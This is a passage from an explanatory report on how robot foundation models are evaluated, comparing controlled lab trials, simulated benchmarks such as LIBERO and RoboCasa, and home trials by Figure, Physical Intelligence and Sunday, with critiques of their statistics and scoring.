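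Some makers now publish long footage alongside counted results. In September 2026, when Figure announced its trials in 30 rented homes, Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video from them. This is still uncommon. Of the six household tasks that Rivière and Denain reviewed in February 2026, only laundry folding and tidying had good evidence of working in new homes and with new objects. Companies had filmed robots doing parts of the other four, including cooking and kitchen cleaning, but had barely tested whether the robots could do them in new homes and with new objects.

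## Controlled trials on real robots in laboratories

Researchers can avoid selecting the best take by fixing the number of attempts in advance and counting all of them. Laboratories do this mostly to compare policies, using robot arms at a table and a person who puts the objects back after each attempt. The results are much better evidence than a video, but how much better depends on the details of the procedure.

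### What a good trial requires

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) describes one of the most careful procedures. "Large behavior model" is Toyota's term for a robot foundation model trained on demonstrations of many tasks.

Moving a cup a few centimeters can turn a success into a failure, so the objects have to start in the same positions for every policy. Toyota's evaluators saw a picture of the required scene laid over the live camera image, and moved the objects until the two matched. The policies then each made one attempt at that arrangement, in random order, before the evaluators set up the next arrangement. If they had tested one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the effect of a change in daylight could have been mistaken for a difference between the policies.

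The evaluators did not know which policy was running. This mattered because they had to decide when to stop a robot that was making no progress, and a person who hopes the new model will win may give it a little longer.

Evaluators scored each attempt by answering written yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure 2.3% of the time. An error of that size hardly matters when policies succeed half the time, but it is more than twice the failure rate of a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts. Laboratories would need more accurate scoring to measure the reliability a factory wants.

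Toyota ran 50 real trials of each policy on each task under each condition. Liao and colleagues say the field usually runs fewer than 15. Even with 50 trials per policy, a simple comparison of two policies with true success rates of 40% and 60% would miss the difference about half the time. The Toyota team therefore relied heavily on results pooled across tasks. It warned of a "significant risk" that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise.

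Evaluators can also learn more from a limited number of trials by choosing which setups to test. Liao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a policy's score in untested setups, then ran each new trial in the setup where the prediction was least certain. With this method, 60 to 80 trials typically matched the accuracy of 100 chosen at random.

### What broad training adds

In 2023, Google DeepMind compared its RT-2 model with RT-1, an earlier Google model trained only on robot recordings. Both succeeded in slightly more than 90% of trials on tasks from the training data, but with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials and RT-1 in 32%. Later studies found a similar pattern. The developers credited RT-2's training on web text and pictures, but RT-2 was also far larger, with up to 55 billion parameters against RT-1's 35 million.

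Toyota's study separated these causes better by using the same network design throughout. The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks. The team then ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones to compare each copy with a policy trained only on that task.

The pretrained and fine-tuned copies did better overall than the single-task policies, both on real robots and in simulation. The advantage was clearest when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks included in the pretraining, the fine-tuned copies were reliably better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the team altered the lighting, textures and camera settings. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was no better than the single-task policies overall, and it was worse on real robots under normal conditions. The study therefore supports broad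 training as a starting point for a specialist model, but gives much weaker support for using one model for every job without fine-tuning.

Pretraining also reduced the number of new demonstrations needed. Toyota designed five long tasks that were absent from the pretraining data. In one, the robot had to core an apple, unsheathe a knife, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away. In another, it had to set a breakfast table. The single-task policy trained on all the breakfast demonstrations never finished, and a pretrained policy given only 15% of them got further. Overall, the team estimated that pretraining cut the data needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three to five.

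After the trials, the team found a coding error that had wrongly scaled some of the pretraining data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team reran a smaller test in simulation, where the corrected model did slightly better under changed conditions. The team tested only one training run of each policy, so the confidence intervals do not include any variation between training runs on the same data.

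In a follow-up from the same institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of extra data help. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Each policy learned from recordings of the target robot, and most also learned from captioned pictures, written descriptions of robot movements, recordings from other kinds of robot, or videos of people.

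These four kinds of data all helped with changed conditions, new tasks and unfamiliar instructions, but none made a statistically significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions, much as with RT-2. Adding the robot's movements to the training data as discrete tokens brought no significant benefit. Pictures and videos paired with language helped most, which suggests that a robot benefits from better understanding of what it sees, even without more practice at moving.

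Lin and colleagues combined the helpful kinds of data in a final model and fine-tuned it on three long tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each. The model averaged 90.2% task completion, but that figure includes partial credit. Because the tasks averaged 13 steps, the share of trials that the robot finished could be much lower. The final model scored 69.4% in the real-robot trials of instruction-following, which also gave partial credit.

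### The same robot with different models

Most developers test their own model against rivals they have fine-tuned themselves, and they may not tune every model with equal care. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compares four policies developed by other people. Each ran on the same two-armed robot, which had to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. ACT is a small policy that learns one task from scratch and takes no instructions. The other three, OpenVLA-OFT (a faster version of OpenVLA), RDT-1B and π0, are pretrained models.

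| Policy | Average success, setup as in training | Same objects, new positions | New objects, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

On the dish-wiping task, ACT scored 86% and π0 87% when the dish was in the same position as in training. When the researchers moved the objects, ACT fell to 36% and π0 only to 85%. Folding the shorts was harder. After 100 demonstrations no policy could do it, and after 200 only π0 could, in about half of its attempts.

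Zhang and colleagues report 50 trials for each result, which would make every success rate a multiple of 2%. Many of the reported rates are odd numbers, so the exact figures may be unreliable. They also fine-tuned π0 on each task separately but OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B on all the tasks together, which may explain part of the gap between π0 and those models. The difference between ACT and π0 is more convincing, because both were trained on one task at a time and the gap after the objects were moved is large.

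Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, and success rates were much lower. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, they tested models on 100 tabletop tasks, with 15 trials of each task on each type of robot and 130 demonstrations per task for fine-tuning. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step within three minutes. Their own model, LingBot-VLA, had the highest average success rate at 16.9%, followed by π0.5 at 13.0% and two other models at 7.3% and 3.9%. They randomized the order of the models and used the same physical robot for each comparison, but they do not describe blind scoring, which would have been valuable because their own model won by about four percentage points.

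The 100 tasks were harder and far more varied, so the results do not show that π0.5 is several times worse than π0. On one type of robot, LingBot-VLA succeeded every time at one task and failed every attempt at more than two dozen others. A laboratory can raise or lower its success rates by choosing different tasks. Toyota aimed for tasks that its policies would complete about half the time, because a task that all policies complete or all fail cannot show which policy is better. Controlled trials are therefore good for ranking policies, but comparing success rates from different laboratories reveals little.

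### Harder tasks and practice on the job

Physical Intelligence called its attempt at the roboticist's challenge tasks the "Robot Olympics". The tasks included turning a key, spreading peanut butter, going through a self-closing door, turning a sock right side out and washing a greasy pan. The roboticist told Scientific American that an operator demonstrated a task hundreds of times. Even with that preparation, the robots' average success rate was about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain.

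With π\*0.6, in November 2025, Physical Intelligence tried to improve performance by letting the robot learn from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. The robot first attempted tasks using what it had learned from demonstrations, while a person corrected some of its mistakes. The company then trained a second network to predict, from any moment in a recording, how many steps remained until the task was done. It labeled a movement "good" if it was a human correction or led to faster progress than this network had predicted, and "bad" otherwise. These labels worked much like the quality scores that the company later used for π0.7. When the policy ran the robot, it always received the "good" label.

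On the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding varied laundry, this practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The company also reported that a robot had made espresso for 13 hours. These are large gains for a method that needs little teleoperation, but the extra speed again offsets much of the gain in reliability. A robot that completes ten tasks an hour and fails in 20% of its attempts fails every 24 minutes on average. If it then completes 20 an hour and fails in 10%, it still fails every 27 minutes, so its owner gets twice as much work done but has to step in almost as often.

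### Shared tests

If developers choose the tasks, run the trials and publish the results, outsiders have to trust them at every stage. Two shared projects try to avoid this.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads testing across seven universities and research institutions, where evaluators used the same model of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. In each trial, an evaluator ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, then recorded which did better. The researchers used more than 600 of these paired trials to rank seven policies, and found the ranking more accurate than one from conventional testing at a single site.

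The project publishes its ranking as Elo scores, the system that chess uses. Under the standard formula, the chance that policy *A* beats policy *B* depends only on the gap between their scores, *R*:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A policy with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The lead does not measure how often either policy finishes the task, because a policy can win without finishing, for example by dropping a cup closer to the shelf than the other policy did.

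Some teams of developers who volunteered as evaluators often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* Even with blinding, a team could recognize its own model by the way it moves and drop the comparisons that are going badly. In the first half of 2026, the leaderboard began flagging policies with few trials. One of them, Spirit, ranked near the top, but with low confidence.

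RoboChallenge tests models on 30 tabletop tasks, using robots that its organizers keep in one place. Each team's model runs on the team's own computers, receiving camera images over the internet and sending back movement commands. All models face the same tasks and scoring, but the organizers can't see what is producing the commands. In the February 2026 standings on Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a model called DM0 led with a success rate of 37.3%, ahead of π0.5 with 17.7% and π0 with 9%.

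Contests also test robots under a deadline. At the 2026 robotics conference ICRA, 48 teams entered a challenge that moved from simulation to remote robots and then to robots on site. The final tasks were turning metal parts to the right angle, loading bottles and scanning parcels. 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026) reports that only one team earned full marks on any on-site task, which it did by using a humanoid for the loading task.

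### Which changes hurt most

Liao and colleagues measured how changes in its surroundings affected the performance of a fine-tuned π0. Moving the object reduced performance most, a new camera angle slightly less, and a new table height least. Changing two of these at once reduced performance by roughly the sum of the separate losses.

The order depends partly on how far the researchers moved each thing. They moved the object about six inches, into parts of the table that the demonstrations did not cover, and the camera about two and a half feet. They changed the table's height by only one inch, to midway between two heights in the training data. A kitchen counter ten inches higher might have reduced performance much more.

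Results from Zhang and colleagues may partly explain why position matters so much. After they moved the objects, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B still brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but then missed the grasp, sometimes by less than a centimeter, because they could not make the last small correction.

Changes in lighting and background usually do less harm, according to earlier studies that Liao and colleagues cite. One likely reason is that developers can easily imitate these changes. Toyota randomly varied the brightness, contrast and color of its training images, which required no new demonstrations. A new object position calls for a different movement, which somebody has to demonstrate. A new camera angle changes the relation between where a cup appears in the picture and where the arm has to reach. Both happen whenever a wheeled robot parks in a slightly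 different spot, so a mobile robot will face these more harmful changes far more often than one fixed to a table.

Robots also fail at following instructions by competently doing the wrong thing. When Zhang and colleagues told a robot to put the sponge in the pot, it sometimes began washing the dish, the other task it knew that involved a sponge. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) isolated the problem in simulation by training a small VLA to pick up named objects, each of which appeared in only some of the possible places. When they put a familiar object in a place where the model had seen only other objects, the success rate fell from 44% to zero, though the robot still grasped something in 31% of trials. The model had evidently learned where each object tended to be and made little use of what it looked like.

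### The prepared table

Even the changed conditions in these trials are mild. The Toyota team first tried a wide range of changes informally, then kept those that were easy to set up and avoided those that made the robot fail from most starting positions. This is sensible for comparing policies, since a trial in which both fail gives no basis for ranking them, but it leaves out the hardest conditions. Wu and colleagues bought standard objects and locked their robots' bases and waists in place, so the robots never had to find a cup in another room or move within reach of it.

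A person also cleans up after every attempt, so these trials don't show the kind of deterioration that Tommoro found when robots repeat tasks. Each of Liao and colleagues' trials took about a minute, including the operator's time setting up the next scene.

A success rate also does not distinguish harmless failures from damaging ones. When Toyota's fine-tuned model was tested on turning a cup upside down in simulation, it never moved from its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials, and each of these counted the same as a dropped cup. Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5 and π0.7 in new homes did not use a prepared table, but a person could still put everything back after a trial.

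## Simulated benchmarks and how well they predict real performance

Laboratory trials are slow, partly because a person has to put the objects back after every attempt. In simulation, a program resets the scene immediately and can give every model the same starting positions. It calculates how the robot and the objects move, generates the images the robot's cameras would capture, and sends them to the model, which returns movement commands. The program also tracks the position of every object, so it can score the attempt. This makes very large tests practical. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran about 4,000 simulated trials of each of three models.

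### What simulators get wrong

A simulated test can mislead if its images or physics differ from reality. Real cameras add noise and blur, and real motors respond with delays. Contact is even harder to reproduce, because whether a cup slips depends on friction and small changes in the shape of the gripper pads.

Many benchmarks keep to rigid objects on a table. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that *RoboLab* leaves out cloth, cables and bags, and includes few tasks that need precise control of force. It therefore doesn't test laundry folding, one of the skills that companies demonstrate most often.

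Researchers can correct some simulation errors by measuring the real robot. The same commands may move a real arm and a simulated one to different places, so Sedlacek and colleagues replayed three recorded movements in simulation and adjusted 14 settings for the joints' friction and inertia until the paths matched closely. This makes the simulated arm's movement more realistic, but not the contact between its gripper and an object such as a cup.

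### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for one arm, such as moving a bowl from a stove to a plate. Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks with the objects shifted slightly. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026), a review of 582 papers, found that LIBERO and two other benchmarks account for over 70% of the papers that use simulation. Several recent models average above 98% on LIBERO. At that level, a difference of one or two percentage points may come from chance or from which saved version of a model the developers chose to test.

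RoboCasa, which simulates kitchens, leaves much more room for improvement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, compared their own model with NVIDIA's GR00T-N1 and two Physical Intelligence models on both benchmarks, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task:

| Model | LIBERO | RoboCasa, all 24 tasks | RoboCasa, picking and placing only |
|---|---|---|---|
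| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| π0 | 94.4% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 41.4% | 21.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 97.9% | 50.0% | 35.3% |

Door and drawer tasks raised the RoboCasa averages, since every model succeeded in at least half of its trials on them. The models did much worse at picking things up and putting them down, which is most of what tidying a room involves. Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 also ranked in opposite order on the two benchmarks. On LIBERO, π0.5 failed little more than half as often as π0, but on RoboCasa it scored slightly lower.

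### Separating skill from memorized movements

A policy could score well on LIBERO by learning one movement for each task and repeating it with small adjustments. Three newer benchmarks test for this by changing the scenes.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven factors separately: object layout, background, lighting, camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording and image noise. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93.3% of trials with new backgrounds and 88.7% with new lighting, but in only 56.4% when the camera moved and 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. Changing the starting pose requires a different movement, as does moving an object on a real table, so memorized movements would produce this pattern.

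The camera result shows that memorization can't be the whole explanation, because moving a camera would not affect a robot that ignored its cameras and replayed a fixed movement. OpenVLA-OFT evidently used its cameras but depended on familiar views. A version without a wrist camera, which moves with the hand, succeeded in only 10.4% of trials with a moved camera.

*RoboSeed* (2026) found a similar pattern in ABot-M0, a model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. It was again weakest when the arm's starting pose changed. Part of the drop may come from how researchers selected the LIBERO-Plus test scenes. They generated 14,000 and kept 10,030, removing those that all or most of their baseline models solved. Even if ABot-M0 had succeeded in every discarded scene, it would have scored only about 86% on the full set, so this filtering does not explain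 at least 11 percentage points of the drop.

Newer models have closed some of the gap. The model introduced in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. It handled 96.2% of the changed starting poses but only 60.9% of the changed camera positions. In the same comparison, π0.5 scored 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) goes further and concludes that scores above 90% "largely reflect rote memorization". Its benchmark changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) ran 200 trials on this benchmark for each combination of task group and type of change, so its results show which changes a model can handle.

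Several things may change at once in a real home. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, therefore made their changes cumulative, with each level keeping the difficulties of the one before:

| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% | 29.0% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| 3 | Objects that swap places, extra objects | 36.0% | 8.8% |
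| 4 | New colors, textures, sizes and kinds of object | 24.1% | 6.4% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% | 4.2% |

The low scores at level 1 are not good evidence of memorization, because the models had only about four demonstrations per task and a trial counted as a failure if it took more than 1.1 times as long as a person needed. The decline from one level to the next is more informative. Across the five models tested, swapping objects' places and adding extra ones lowered scores the most, by an average of 12.7 percentage points, while rewording the instructions lowered them by about three.

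The researchers also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from LIBERO-Plus instead of their own 2,520, and it scored 0.9% at level 1. The LIBERO-Plus recordings had new lighting, backgrounds and camera angles, but their arm movements came from the original LIBERO. More pictures of the same movements evidently did little to prepare the model for tasks that needed different movements.

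### Tests built to be unfamiliar

Three benchmarks from 2026 are designed to separate testing from training more strictly. RoboLab-120, from Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA, has 120 pick-and-place tasks and uses simulation only for testing. The models were trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings. π0.5 had the highest success rate at 28.0%, followed by π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens) at 15.5%, GR00T N1.6 at 7.2%, π0 at 5.0% and PaliGemma at 3.4%. With vague instructions, π0.5's success rate fell to 15.3%.

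On the hardest tasks, π0.5 finished only 13.5% of its trials but earned 44% of the available partial credit, so it often starts correctly and makes a mistake later. That is more promising than failing at the first step, but a person would still have to finish most of the tasks.

Guru and colleagues tested π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 on the eight tasks of MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, which include picking an object out of clutter, retrieving one from a drawer and holding a hot pan by its handle. No model exceeded 30% on any task, and none retrieved the object from the drawer. The tasks were physically possible, because the researchers kept only scenes that a planning program with exact knowledge of them could solve.

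One of the failed tasks required remembering which of two mugs had fallen over a ball, which the models could not do because they keep no memory of earlier images. Tests with clutter are more informative. When five or more objects were close to the target, success rates were less than half of those with none nearby, mainly because the robots went for the wrong object. Fewer than a fifth of the DROID recordings that the researchers sampled had even four objects that close, so more varied training data might help considerably.

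X2Real, from the company X Square Robot, covers 44 tasks and provides demonstrations for fine-tuning. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares four models on tabletop tasks, first in conditions like those of the demonstrations and then in unfamiliar ones:

| Model | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Partial credit, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall-oss-preview | 53.9% | 34.3% | 56.6% |
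| π0.5 | 26.1% | 16.1% | 37.8% |
| DreamZero | 4.9% | 3.5% | 32.1% |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 14.1% |

X Square Robot's lead should be treated with some caution because the two Wall-OSS models are its own, although all four models were trained on the same demonstrations. Partial credit and success rates differed most on tasks requiring precision. No model ever completed the screw-driving task, but each received about a fifth of the credit.

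X2Real also shows that models are not always robust to a new background. In three tasks for a wheeled robot, wall-oss-preview's success rate fell from 58.3% to 5.0% when only the background and the look of the table changed. Its training demonstrations for those tasks all came from one green-walled booth. The models that performed well with new backgrounds elsewhere were probably trained on more varied data.

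None of these three benchmarks tested π0.7 or Helix 2.5, so the best robot models of late 2026 may do better. General-purpose models are catching up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 36.2% of X2Real's unfamiliar trials, slightly more than wall-oss-preview, though the simulation paused while the model computed each move.

### How closely simulated results match real ones

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

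REALM provides some of the best evidence on how well simulation predicts real performance. Sedlacek and colleagues ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, covering three models, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Progress scores in simulation correlated strongly with those in reality and were usually close to them. The full benchmark's results also broadly match the real-robot trials of Liao and colleagues on which changes cause the most trouble. Unfamiliar objects and new object positions affected the models most, while lighting and blur affected them least. However, REALM's real trials all took place in one laboratory setup, so simulation may predict real performance less well elsewhere.

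There is less evidence for the newer benchmarks. RoboLab-120 ranked four models in the same order as RoboArena's real-world comparisons, but this would happen by chance one time in 24. The correlation between the scores was 0.68. Guru and colleagues compared five models on picking objects out of clutter, using 295 real trials and 1,000 simulated trials per model. The simulated and real rankings again matched, and the correlation was 0.79.

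X Square Robot compared one model's simulated and real results on eight tasks and found a correlation of 0.84 for partial credit and 0.74 for success. On the five simpler tasks, the correlation for success was 0.96. On the other three, which needed precision, results were much worse in simulation than on the real robot. The robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones. After a failed placement in simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold, leaving the robot in a situation it had not trained for.

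Simulated scores can overstate or understate real performance. A model fine-tuned in the simulator can score too high because it has learned the quirks of the simulated scenes. A model trained only on real robots may score too low because the simulated images and physics are unfamiliar to it. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* concludes that a simulator predicts real performance only for the kinds of robot, task and camera on which researchers have checked it. SimplerEnv, for example, matched real results well on its original two robot setups but failed to predict the performance of more recent general-purpose models.

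A well-matched simulator is useful for choosing between models and finding their weaknesses, but much less useful for showing that a robot is reliable. Even a small mismatch with reality, like the scoring errors in Toyota's trials, can be larger than the failure rate being measured.

### What the final state hides

Most benchmarks check only where the objects end up. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the plate can still pass if the plate reaches the right place. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that this scoring hides unsafe contact and routes that would be unacceptable on a real robot. In 57.9% of the papers it reviewed, success rate was the only main measure.

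Benchmarks can count a trial as a success even when the robot made a mistake or struggled with the task. In one successful RoboLab trial, the robot also put an orange in the bin, though its instructions didn't mention one. When Guru and colleagues stopped checking which part of an object the robot had grasped, success rates roughly doubled, but about half of the successes under this looser scoring would have been mistakes if the pan had been hot. In X Square Robot's comparison, the model put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. These rates are fairly close, but the real robot picked up the spoon on its first try, while the simulated robot typically needed many.

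Simulators are well suited to catching such problems because they can record every contact. RoboLab automatically logs wrong grasps, dropped objects and collisions with the gripper. Few developers report similar data, and the share of papers with safety measurements did not grow meaningfully between 2023 and 2026.

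## Trials in homes the robot had never seen

Homes are harder for robots to work in than laboratories. The household has chosen the furniture, and the robot has to find its way around it to reach its work, whereas in a laboratory its base can be fixed within reach. Developers usually test whether a robot can handle this by taking it to a home that is absent from its training data, giving it a chore it was trained on, and counting its successes.

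That count mixes failures caused by an unfamiliar home with failures that would have happened anywhere. Telling them apart also requires the robot's success rate in familiar places. In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up that makes a wheeled home robot called Memo, calls the difference between the success rates in familiar and new places the generalization gap.

### A hundred homes of training data

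In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in three real homes that were not in the training data. Two-armed robots on wheels put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets. The training data included only about 400 hours of robots like these doing housework, recorded in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, laboratory recordings and captioned pictures from the web.

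The company also trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes, up to 104, and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. Scores rose with the number of homes. The version trained on 104 homes did about as well as a comparison model the company had trained on recordings from the test rooms themselves, so the unfamiliar rooms had little effect on its performance.

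π0.5's scores dropped when Physical Intelligence trained it without recordings from other kinds of robot, so the data from the 104 homes was not enough on its own. The robot was still not dependable after the gap closed. The scores gave credit for partly finished work, and the company acknowledged that π0.5 did not always succeed on the first try in new homes.

Physical Intelligence reported that a later model, π\*0.6, which had been trained on its own attempts, folded laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The model had learned to fold before, but had not seen these clothes. One run of that length is impressive but leaves wide uncertainty about how often the robot needs help. A robot that needed help every 40 minutes on average would still get through two hours without it about one time in 20.

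With π0.7, the company tried multi-step jobs with appliances in unfamiliar kitchens. It also transferred skills between robots. One robot folded laundry although the training data contained no recordings of that robot folding anything. This was zero-shot only for the combination of robot and task, because other robots in the data had folded laundry. Such transfer may let a company redesign its robot's arms without collecting all its data again. It matters less to a householder, who keeps the same robot and needs it to cope with changing rooms and objects.

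### Figure's 30 rented homes

Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its Figure 03 humanoids attempted three chores 140 times each, for a total of 420 trials, or about 14 per home. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, announced the results on September 17, 2026, and linked to the company's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*.

The robot had been trained on the chores, but the homes and objects were new to it. Figure had fine-tuned a separate policy for each chore on data from other places, and it used the same three policies, unchanged, in every home. According to PyTorchKR, Figure did not use results from the test homes to choose which saved version of a policy to run. Staff set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the trials. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the fine-tuning data, and a person reviewed the check.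 The trials used the beds, sofas and folding surfaces already in each home.

Before a trial, staff scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, dropped the towels without arranging them, or pulled the bedding out of place. There was no partial credit. Folding a towel but not getting it into the basket counted as a failure, as did running out of time or needing a person to step in for safety.

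| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Time limit | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
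| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Total | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the total without pretraining, and most press reports repeat it, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

These tasks are hard for a humanoid, which has to walk between pieces of furniture, keep its balance while reaching, and handle cloth as well as solid objects. If success at one chore did not affect the odds of another, the robot would still complete all three only about one time in six.

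The time limits were generous. The trials allowed up to 15 minutes for the toys, whereas 智东西 reported that one tidy-up in Figure's footage took about a minute and a half. A person handed Figure's robot the basket in that clip, so it doesn't show the robot tidying with nobody home.

### What the pretraining contributed

The two columns of results come from policies with the same network design, fine-tuning data and test conditions. The policies differed only in whether Figure had first pretrained the network on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind, which presumably means that the scorers did not know which policy was running.

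The gain is too large to be due to chance. Trials in the same home are not independent, but even under the most pessimistic assumption, which counts each home as one trial, the 95% confidence intervals would not overlap. They would run from about 39% to 72% with pretraining and from about 3% to 24% without it.

However, the pretrained policy beat a network that started from random numbers, whereas Helix 02 and most other VLAs start from a VLM. The trial therefore shows that pretraining on videos of people helps a great deal compared with no pretraining, but not whether it helps more than starting from a VLM. Testing a third policy built on a VLM would have answered that.

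Figure also reported that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data, which 腾讯科技 takes as a sign that the model was not simply trained heavily on them. But the collection is very large. At the rate of upload when Figure introduced Index, 1.90% of one day's video would be about 800 hours, before Figure discarded the poor recordings. The training data may well include many recordings of people folding towels, though not in these homes.

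Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy for one of the same chores, which had been trained on data from the place where it would be tested. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate across the 30 unfamiliar homes, with half as much task-specific data. This suggests that pretraining on human data can remove the need to record data in each customer's home, which would make every sale expensive.

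Helix 2.5 succeeded in 40% to 67% of its trials, depending on the chore, so the older Helix 02 presumably failed at least a third of the time in a room it had trained in. Nothing in Figure's videos of Helix 02 tidying a living room and a bedroom indicated such a failure rate.

### The dispute over 56%

Two of Figure's competitors criticized the results within days, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) sets out their arguments. Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday and one of the main developers of ACT, wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. He considered the 183 failures the important number. A robot that works occasionally in an unfamiliar house is a research result, but a family with small children and glassware needs to know that it can leave the robot unattended.

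Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoid systems, went further. He praised Figure for publishing its success rate but argued that the rate proved that imitation learning does not generalize. In his view, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place.

Zhao's point is hard to dispute, even though he has a commercial interest in making it. Ensslen's point depends on his definition, which counts every failure in a new home as a failure to generalize. But a robot that fails just as often in a familiar home has no particular trouble with new ones. If Helix 2.5 really did as well in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did in a familiar one, most of its failures probably happened because it is unreliable at the chore in any home.

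Comparing Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 can't settle the matter, because they are different models. Helix 2.5's own success rate in the places where Figure collected the fine-tuning data would settle it. A rate of 60% there would leave little support for Ensslen's argument, but 95% would mean that new homes were causing most of the failures.

极客公园 raises a more specific worry. A VLA may have learned to match pictures with movements, so when it fails in a situation its training did not cover, it repeats the same movement without detecting why. When Helix 2.5 was badly placed, however, it sometimes stepped back and changed its stance, or walked around to the other side of the bed. According to 爱范儿, Figure also recorded at least one success in every home. Neither fact shows how often the robot recovered when it needed to.

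Figure argues that more data will address its critics' concerns. It cites a scaling curve that relates the amount of human video to the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement, but a lower prediction error does not directly show how many beds the robot can make.

### Sunday's laundry trials

In July 2026, two months before Figure's announcement, Sunday reported that its ACT-2 model had folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it had never seen. Sunday's robot, Memo, took each garment from a pile or basket, folded it on or beside a bed and added it to a stack. Sunday used one version of the model throughout and collected no data in the test homes.

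The trials covered nine types of clothing, in sizes from XXS to 8XL, but left out socks and underwear, which people normally pair or sort. Sunday set its scoring rules beforehand. One trained annotator graded each attempt and a second reviewed the grade. The company published the videos, so outsiders can check the scoring. It rated 98.3% of finished folds four or five stars out of five. A fold lost a star for faults such as edges more than two inches out of line.

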